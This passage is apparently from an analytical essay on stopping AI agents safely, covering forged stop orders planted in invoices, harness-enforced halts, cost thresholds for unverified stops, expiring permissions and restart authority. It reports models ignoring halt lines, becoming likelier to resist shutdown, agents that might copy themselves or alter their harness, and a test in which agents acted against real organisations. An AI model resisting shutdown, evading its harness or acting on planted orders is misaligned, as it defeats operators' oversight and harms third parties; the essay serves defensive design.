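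The benchmark is convincing evidence that text can stop agents, but poor support for relying on text to stop the agents that should be stopped. Each result comes from a single run, and the benchmark records whether the agent stopped, not whether it caused harm. Success rates against malicious agents would probably be lower on real websites, because some agents would never visit the page or would remove the text before it reached the model.

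### What follows if unsigned text can stop an agent

If text alone can stop an agent, anyone who can write something the agent reads has a form of kill authority. The company may list three people who can stop the reviewing agent, but any supplier who sends an invoice can also try. A signature check on the official channel doesn't prevent this, because the attacker doesn't use that channel.

Agents that read the most material from strangers are the most exposed to false orders. In the invoice system, that is the reviewing agent, which is also the most dangerous one to lose. If it passes a supplier's text on to the payment agent and the supervisor, all three may read the same false order. An order that works on one agent will probably work on others that use the same model.

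Unsigned stop text is also likely to stop honest agents rather than attackers' agents. A company usually wants its honest agent to follow reasonable requests, but an attacker can tell his own agent to ignore them. KILLBENCH's results fit this pattern, although they come from separate tests.

Making models more suspicious would reduce these false stops. But as long as the operator's own orders also arrive as text, models would be less likely to follow those too, as Qwen's results show.

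### Enforcing the stop in the harness

The operator can avoid this conflict by stopping the agent without asking the model. As Perez points out, ordinary software carries out the model's requests, so the operator can impose a stop in that software regardless of what the model writes.

*Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (Munirathinam, 2026) proposes a standard line of text that a server can send to tell a running agent to halt, and compares leaving the decision to the model with enforcing the halt in the harness. When the model decided, agents stopped in 28 of 120 trials. Gemini 2.5 Flash accounted for 20 of these, and the other five models stopped in 8 of their 100 trials. Altogether, the agents took 195 further actions after the order. Munirathinam then added a program to the harness that scanned every tool result for the line and ended the run when it appeared. This stopped all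 120 agents before they could take another action.

The perfect score follows from the design, because the program never gives the model another turn. The trials mainly confirm that the program worked with six real models. It didn't stop any of the 60 agents that received no halt line.

Another of his experiments shows why a clearer message is not enough. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini overlooked the halt line in all 20 trials when it appeared in a tool's output. When he put it in the conversation instead, they acknowledged it in all 20 trials but finished their task. These are old models, and Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped in 16 of 20 trials when the line was in the tool output, so the result doesn't hold for every model. Firmer instructions may not help either. Perez cites experiments by Schlatter and colleagues in which most models became more likely to resist shutdown when the instruction to allow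 it was moved into the system prompt, the standing instructions that normally take priority over a user's message.

Munirathinam's program halts the agent when it reads an unsigned line of text. His 60 control trials contained only harmless tool output, so they did not test forged halt lines. An attacker who put the right line into an invoice would stop the reviewing agent every time, even if its model would have recognised the trick. Munirathinam accepts that a malicious server could misuse the signal, and describes it as a cooperative convention, not a security measure. Enforcing halt lines without verifying them therefore prevents missed stops but makes the agent even easier to stop by forgery.

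The harness therefore has to enforce the stop, but only after the verifier has checked the signature and the sender's authority. When the head of accounts sends a valid order, the verifier passes the result to the harness, which rejects new tool calls from the payment agent, cancels pending ones and stops calling the model. This prevents the agent from delaying the stop to complete a nearly finished task, or from misreading VERIFIED as a failure. The harness ignores a false order in an invoice because the order didn't come through the verifier.

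This also lets the company make its models less likely to obey stop orders. A genuine order now works whether or not the model accepts it, so the operator can instruct the model to treat every stop order in an invoice as part of the invoice and report it to a person. With such a harness, Qwen's refusal to obey any of the planted orders becomes an advantage, and its tendency to question genuine ones does no harm. A false order can still trigger an agent's own stop function, so that function should only suspend the agent.

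Enforcement matters more when many agents have to stop together. Fable 5 gave a valid stop in 93.9% of its Terminal-Bench trials with the protocol. If ten agents each stopped independently with that probability, all ten would stop only 53% of the time.

The strongest argument for giving the model some say in a shutdown is that an abrupt stop can do damage. A payment agent might have recorded a payment as sent without sending it, and the model may be able to report this when the harness can't. Munirathinam's proposed standard lets an agent take the minimal step needed to leave things in a safe state before it stops. The harness could give the model 30 seconds and a single tool for writing a handover note, then end the run whether or not the note is finished. The sender should decide in the signed command whether to allow this, because a hijacked agent could fill the note with false information.

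Enforcement works only on agents that run inside a harness the operator controls, so it doesn't help a website owner who faces a stranger's agent. It also fails if the agent can change the harness or start a copy of itself elsewhere. In such cases, a model that stops when asked is still a valuable backup, and tests like ShutdownMod can measure how good a backup it is. But these tests start when the request arrives, so, as Biyani and colleagues point out, an agent that persuaded its operator never to send one would score as fully compliant.

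## What to do when a stop cannot be verified

Some genuine stop orders will fail verification. The head of accounts may have left her signing device at home, the registry of public keys may be offline, or the warning may come from a supplier who has no key. The company has to decide in advance what should happen to the payment agent in these cases.

One side would obey any plausible stop, because a needless halt usually does little harm and a hijacked agent can do a lot of damage while people argue about credentials. Harshil Parikh, an executive at the security company Checkmarx, says in Professional Security's *NCSC, comments on agentic AI* that someone must be able to stop an agent "immediately, without a meeting". The same urgency motivates this position, though he wasn't discussing unsigned orders.

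Others argue that an agent should refuse every order it can't verify, because if unsigned stops worked, anyone who could send the agent a message could attack it by shutting it down. The AEGIS draft follows this approach by requiring the system to deny a kill command from anyone without authority.

### What each mistake costs

Let p be the probability that the stop is warranted, given everything the company knows about the message. C_missed is the cost of ignoring a warranted stop, and C_false is the cost of obeying an unwarranted one. On average, ignoring the message costs p·C_missed and obeying it costs (1 − p)·C_false. Obeying is cheaper when

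(1 − p)·C_false < p·C_missed

which rearranges to

p > C_false / (C_false + C_missed)

The table applies this rule to three orders. The figures are invented, and a missed stop costs €50,000 in each case. Terminating the payment agent erases its working memory and requires new credentials. Terminating the reviewing agent is much more expensive because, in this example, payments then go through without review.

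| Unverified order | Cost of a false stop | Obey if p is above |
|---|---|---|
| Terminate the payment agent | €2,000 | 3.8% |
| Terminate the reviewing agent | €40,000 | 44.4% |
| Suspend the payment agent | €100 | 0.2% |

Each side is therefore right about some orders. A vague warning is enough reason to suspend the payment agent, but nobody should terminate the reviewing agent because of a message that is probably false.

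When someone asks for a termination, the company can also suspend the payment agent. The rule compares obeying only with doing nothing, so the first row seems to support terminating the agent on quite weak evidence too. Suppose a caller with a bad phone line claims to be the head of accounts, and 5% of such calls turn out to be warranted. On average, ignoring the call costs €2,500, terminating the agent costs €1,900 and suspending it costs €95.

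Termination is better than suspension only if a suspended agent can still do harm, for instance through a sub-agent that the suspension missed. If that harm would cost €1,000, termination is worth its extra €1,900 only when p is above 65.5%. A stranger's phone call rarely justifies that much confidence, but a verified command from the head of accounts usually does, even though someone may have deceived her.

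To decide on a suspension, the company only has to judge whether p is above 0.2%. Most requests through a channel that the operator really uses will pass that test. A stop order inside an invoice probably won't, because the operator has no reason to write one there. The orders that Biyani and colleagues planted in files, for example, were all false.

The costs matter more, and the company can change them. The bank's limit of €5,000 in fifteen minutes, for example, caps the loss from a missed stop at €5,000 if someone reacts within that time. The threshold for terminating the payment agent then rises from 3.8% to 28.6%, and the threshold for suspending it from 0.2% to 2%. A spending limit therefore makes it safer to ignore doubtful orders. If the company also holds unreviewed payments, a false stop of the reviewing agent only delays payments, so the threshold for stopping that agent falls.

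The UK's NCSC recommends similar reasoning for automated defences against attacks. According to ITPro's *NCSC talks up agents for cyber defense*, the agency has a framework for estimating the risk of each defensive action, so that defenders can automate the least risky ones first. Dave Chismon, its chief technology officer for architecture, warned that researchers still have to find ways to prove that "low risk" actions really are low risk. The company should likewise check the €100 figure for a suspension by suspending the agent on a busy day and counting the late payments.

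### An attacker who keeps asking

An attacker who learns that the company obeys unsigned requests can send as many as he likes. At the 0.2% threshold, the company can afford 500 false suspensions for each €50,000 loss it prevents, but a simple script could send that many requests in an afternoon.

The cost per suspension may also rise. If a person needs fifteen minutes to clear each one, 32 requests can keep the payment agent idle for an eight-hour day. At €100 each, those suspensions cost €3,200. But if it is the last day of the quarter and the missed deadlines cost €20,000, each suspension costs €625 on average, and the threshold rises to 1.2%.

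Meanwhile p falls. If the attacker sends 32 false requests on each of the 250 working days in a year, and one genuine unsigned request arrives that year, p is about 0.01%. This is far below either threshold, so the company should ignore the requests. So a rule that worked well before anyone knew about it can fail once attackers respond to it.

The company can reduce the damage by letting each channel cause only a few unverified suspensions. After two false suspensions in a day, for example, further requests through that channel would alert a person but leave the agent running. An attacker could reach the limit on purpose and then start the fraud, so the limit must not apply to signed commands or to detectors that watch the agent's behaviour.

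The verifier can still reject an unsigned message as a kill command and pass it on as an alarm. The harness can then suspend the agent under a rule the operator set beforehand. The log should record that an unverified message triggered the suspension, so that nobody later assumes the head of accounts ordered it.

### Warnings from people without a key

People harmed by an agent may have no connection to the company that runs it, so they can't sign a stop command that the company's verifier would accept. The NCSC's interim advice, *Managing the cyber risk of agentic AI*, covers this case. The agency published it as a blog post on 20 August 2026 and intends to replace it with formal guidance. Turner, in *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security*, quotes it as saying that organisations should always be able to halt an agent immediately when an incident is "detected or reported".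 This means organisations should be able to stop an agent, but it doesn't oblige them to do so after every report.

The NCSC also wants outsiders to be able to tell whose agent is contacting them. Turner mentions using internet addresses whose owners anyone can look up, and including identifying information in the agent's messages. In July 2026, Hugging Face didn't know whose agents were attacking it, so it had nobody to call. An attacker could copy another company's identifying text and provoke complaints about the wrong agent, but that company can easily check a complaint that gives an address and a time against its own network logs. If the logs match, p rises well above 0.2%, even without a signature.

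The advice also affects how a company can stop an agent. The NCSC suggests that a proxy, a program between the agent and other services, could add credentials to the agent's requests so that the agent never sees them. In the invoice system, the operator could then cut off the payment agent by telling the proxy to stop adding the bank password. Because the other agents could keep using the bank and the operator could reverse the decision in seconds, this is a good way to suspend an agent on weak evidence.

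Cutting the network is less selective, and how well it works depends on where the model runs. Heaton (2026), in *NCSC has written the rules for AI that acts on its own*, lists the four levels of network access in the NCSC's advice: unrestricted access, approved destinations only, the model's own service only, and no outside access. At the third level, cutting a single connection leaves the agent without a model. At the fourth, the model runs in the same sealed environment as the agent, with no outside connection to cut, so the operator has to be able to halt the machine itself.

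### When the kill endpoint is unreachable

Silence is harder to handle than a message that nobody can verify, because it may mean either that nobody wants to stop the agent or that someone is blocking the order.

Sharif's rule requires a platform to treat an agent as revoked when its kill endpoint is unreachable. This is called failing closed, which means stopping by default when the system can't complete a check. The rule has a sensible purpose. Without it, an attacker who had hijacked the payment agent could keep it running by taking the endpoint offline.

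But the rule also lets anyone who can block the endpoint stop the agent. An attacker might flood it with traffic, cut a cable or tamper with the system that translates its name into a network address. None of this requires a key, so the verifier's checks don't apply. In the draft's example certificate, the address belongs to the platform's general kill service. If several agents share such a service, one attack stops them all.

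If the reviewing agent and the payment agent have separate endpoints, the attacker can block only the reviewing agent's endpoint. The payment agent then keeps making payments unless the company holds those that haven't been reviewed.

Ordinary faults can also cut off access to the endpoint. An endpoint that works 99.9% of the time is unreachable for nearly nine hours a year. Sharif recommends making the endpoint highly available and hosting it on different infrastructure from the agent. Separate hosting protects the endpoint from a hijacked agent but adds a network link that can fail.

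The draft does not specify how often the platform must test the endpoint, or how many failed attempts make it count as unreachable. Who does the testing also matters, because the platform may reach the endpoint over an internal network while the head of accounts, on the public internet, gets no answer. The platform would then detect no fault and let the agent keep running, even though the only person who wants to stop it cannot.

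It's also unclear whether an agent that the platform treats as revoked counts as killed. If it does, the company needs a new certificate for each of the forty agents after a one-minute fault. Suppose one endpoint failure in a hundred hides an attack that warrants a stop, so p is 1%. Under the cost rule, that exceeds the payment agent's threshold for suspension (0.2%) but not its threshold for termination (3.8%). Failing closed is therefore reasonable for this agent only if the platform can lift the stop once contact returns.

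Failing open means letting the agent continue. This suits an agent whose absence is more dangerous than its misbehaviour, such as one that defends a network and has no trusted replacement. It's a poor choice for a payment agent. If an attacker blocked the endpoint for a day, a hijacked agent paying one fraudulent invoice every ten seconds could pay 8,640 of them.

A grace period is a compromise between stopping immediately and running indefinitely when contact is lost. The agent might continue for ten minutes and then stop. Short faults won't stop it, and a hijacked agent can pay at most 60 more invoices. But an attacker who can block the endpoint for ten minutes can still cause a false stop. An attacker who wants the agent to keep running can discard only the kill requests and let the platform's test messages through. The endpoint then appears healthy, so the grace period never starts.

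### Permission that runs out

Short-lived permissions deal with this selective blocking by making the agent's access end unless it is renewed. The payment agent gets a signed permission that lasts ten minutes, and a renewal service replaces it every five minutes. The bank, or the gateway in front of it, refuses any payment without a current permission. To stop the agent, the operator tells the renewal service to stop issuing permissions. The agent then loses access when its current permission expires, even if no kill request reaches its platform.

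The table compares the four rules. The last column assumes that the operator can still reach the renewal service.

| Rule | Two-minute network fault | Attacker blocks all contact | Attacker blocks only kill requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fail closed | Agent stops | Agent stops at once | Agent keeps running |
| Fail open | Agent keeps running | Agent keeps running | Agent keeps running |
| Ten-minute grace period | Agent keeps running | Agent stops after ten minutes | Agent keeps running |
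| Ten-minute permission | Agent keeps running | Agent stops within ten minutes | Agent stops within ten minutes |

Expiring permission doesn't prevent false stops. Anyone who blocks an agent's renewals for ten minutes stops it, and anyone who blocks the renewal service stops every agent that depends on it. The company can make this harder by running two renewal services on separate networks, but to stop an agent it then has to cancel the agent's renewals on both.

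A shorter permission reduces the risk of a missed stop but raises the risk of a false one. A one-minute permission would end a hijacked agent's access sooner, but would also stop the agent during any fault that lasts longer than a minute. The tolerance for differences between clocks extends every permission. Sharif allows up to five minutes, so a service may accept a ten-minute permission for fifteen.

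The shortest certificates he recommends, for agents with a single task, last one to 24 hours. That is too long to replace a kill switch, since an agent paying one invoice every ten seconds could pay 360 in an hour. According to Turner, the NCSC advises giving credentials the shortest practical lifetime. A company could keep the longer-lasting certificate to identify the agent and use a separate payment permission that expires after ten minutes.

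The renewal service should check for stop orders and alarms before it renews each permission. If it renews automatically without checking, a hijacked agent can run forever on a series of ten-minute permissions. The service could also require the head of accounts or her deputy to sign a new permission for the whole system every morning. Then, even if an attacker cut the operator off from the service, the agents would stop within a day.

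### What happens before the stop takes effect

Even a verified order takes time to reach every system. AEGIS requires that every gateway in the deployment stop accepting the agent within 60 seconds of a kill command. Sharif's draft recommends that certificate authorities update the certificate status they report within 60 seconds of a revocation.

The AEGIS ceiling is a required limit on the whole process, while Sharif's recommended target covers only the time until the authority updates its answer. A bank or supplier still has to request that answer. Sharif recommends that services check at every interaction, because an agent can do significant damage between checks. If a service reuses the last answer for ten minutes, it may accept a revoked agent for eleven minutes.

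The damage is the agent's speed multiplied by the delay in stopping it. A hijacked agent that copies 50 customer records a second would take 3,000 in one minute and 33,000 in eleven. Stopping the agent afterwards would not get the records back.

The time before anyone gives the order often matters more. On 28 July 2026, AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, noticed unusual data transfers during a test of agents' hacking skills. In ten of the test's 122 runs, an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations on the internet. The institute contained the incident within roughly an hour of discovering it. At the invented rate of 50 records a second, an hour is enough for 180,000 records, so reacting sooner would help much more than shortening the final minute.

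A stop may also reach different gateways at different times. The AEGIS draft warns that one gateway may still permit an agent that another has already refused. A hijacked payment agent refused by the first gateway could then try the second. The draft says it is better to send revocations to every gateway at once than to wait for each gateway to request them.

A gateway that has lost its connection can't receive a revocation or tell whether one has been issued. To guarantee the 60-second ceiling, it has to refuse every agent once its last update is 60 seconds old. In effect, an agent's permission expires within a minute unless the gateway receives a new update, so an attacker who isolates a gateway for a minute can stop all the agents that use it. A company that finds this unacceptable has to accept a longer delay before a revocation takes effect.

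Two other rules in the draft help when it is unclear whether a stop order arrived. Repeating a revocation must succeed without an error, so the head of accounts can send the order again if no acknowledgement arrives. If a payment was waiting for a person's approval when the stop took effect, the system must check it again against the new permissions before it goes ahead. Otherwise someone could approve the payment the next morning, after the agent had lost its authority.

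### Who may restart an agent

Restarting an agent undoes a stop, so strict rules for stopping agents do little good if the rules for restarting them are weak. Suppose the company requires two people to sign a termination but lets the supervisor agent start a new payment agent whenever one is missing. An attacker who controls the supervisor can replace the terminated agent in seconds. The rules on who may restart an agent therefore have to cover starting a replacement with the same task and permissions.

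Both drafts require a new identity after a kill, but a new identity doesn't show that anyone has fixed the problem. In the AEGIS example, the company issues the new identity only after it has dealt with the compromise. Sharif's draft requires the certificate authority to check that an authorised platform made the request for the company that owns the agent. It doesn't require anyone to confirm that somebody investigated the kill, so a platform could request a new identity immediately afterwards.

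The costs are another reason to be cautious about restarting. Restarting a payment agent that is still hijacked may cost €50,000, while leaving a healthy one idle for another fifteen minutes costs €100. By the same rule as before, the head of accounts should restart the agent only when the chance that it's still hijacked is below 0.2%, the same level of suspicion that is enough to suspend it.

A restart should therefore need at least as much authority as the stop it cancels. Only a person should lift a detector's suspension, as Larsson's draft also requires. If the head of accounts suspends the agent, one deputy shouldn't be able to restart it alone, though two might do so together when she is away. If two people ordered a termination, two should approve the replacement. The resume command should also name the stop it lifts. Otherwise, clearing a detector's false alarm could also cancel a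 suspension that the head of accounts had ordered for a different reason.

Strict rules for restarting make every false stop last longer, which helps an attacker who only wants to delay payments. An unverified suspension at two in the morning might keep the agent idle until the office opens. Letting the suspension expire after fifteen minutes would avoid this, but a real hijacker could then wait for it to expire. If p is 5%, the expected loss from an unreviewed restart is €2,500, far more than a few idle hours at night usually cost. On the last evening of the quarter, when waiting might cost €20,000, the threshold rises to 28.6% and a quick restart may be worth the risk. Paying the most urgent invoices by hand would be safer.

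Before the restart, someone has to find out what the agent left behind. Gulf News recommends checking unfinished transactions, correcting records and looking for scheduled work that is still active. It also says the company should agree beforehand who approves a restart, because technical staff may know how to disconnect a system while business and risk staff know what an interruption affects. For the payment agent, the verifier could require signatures from both an engineer, who confirms that the hijacking is over, and the head of accounts, who confirms the state of the payments.

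Whoever investigates an unverified stop should work from records that the agent couldn't have altered. The NCSC recommends protecting agents' logs and, where possible, preventing any changes to them. It also suggests that organisations may want to run new agents during office hours at first, when more people are watching, and extend the agents' hours once the controls have proved effective. The same precaution suits an agent returning to service after a suspected hijacking.
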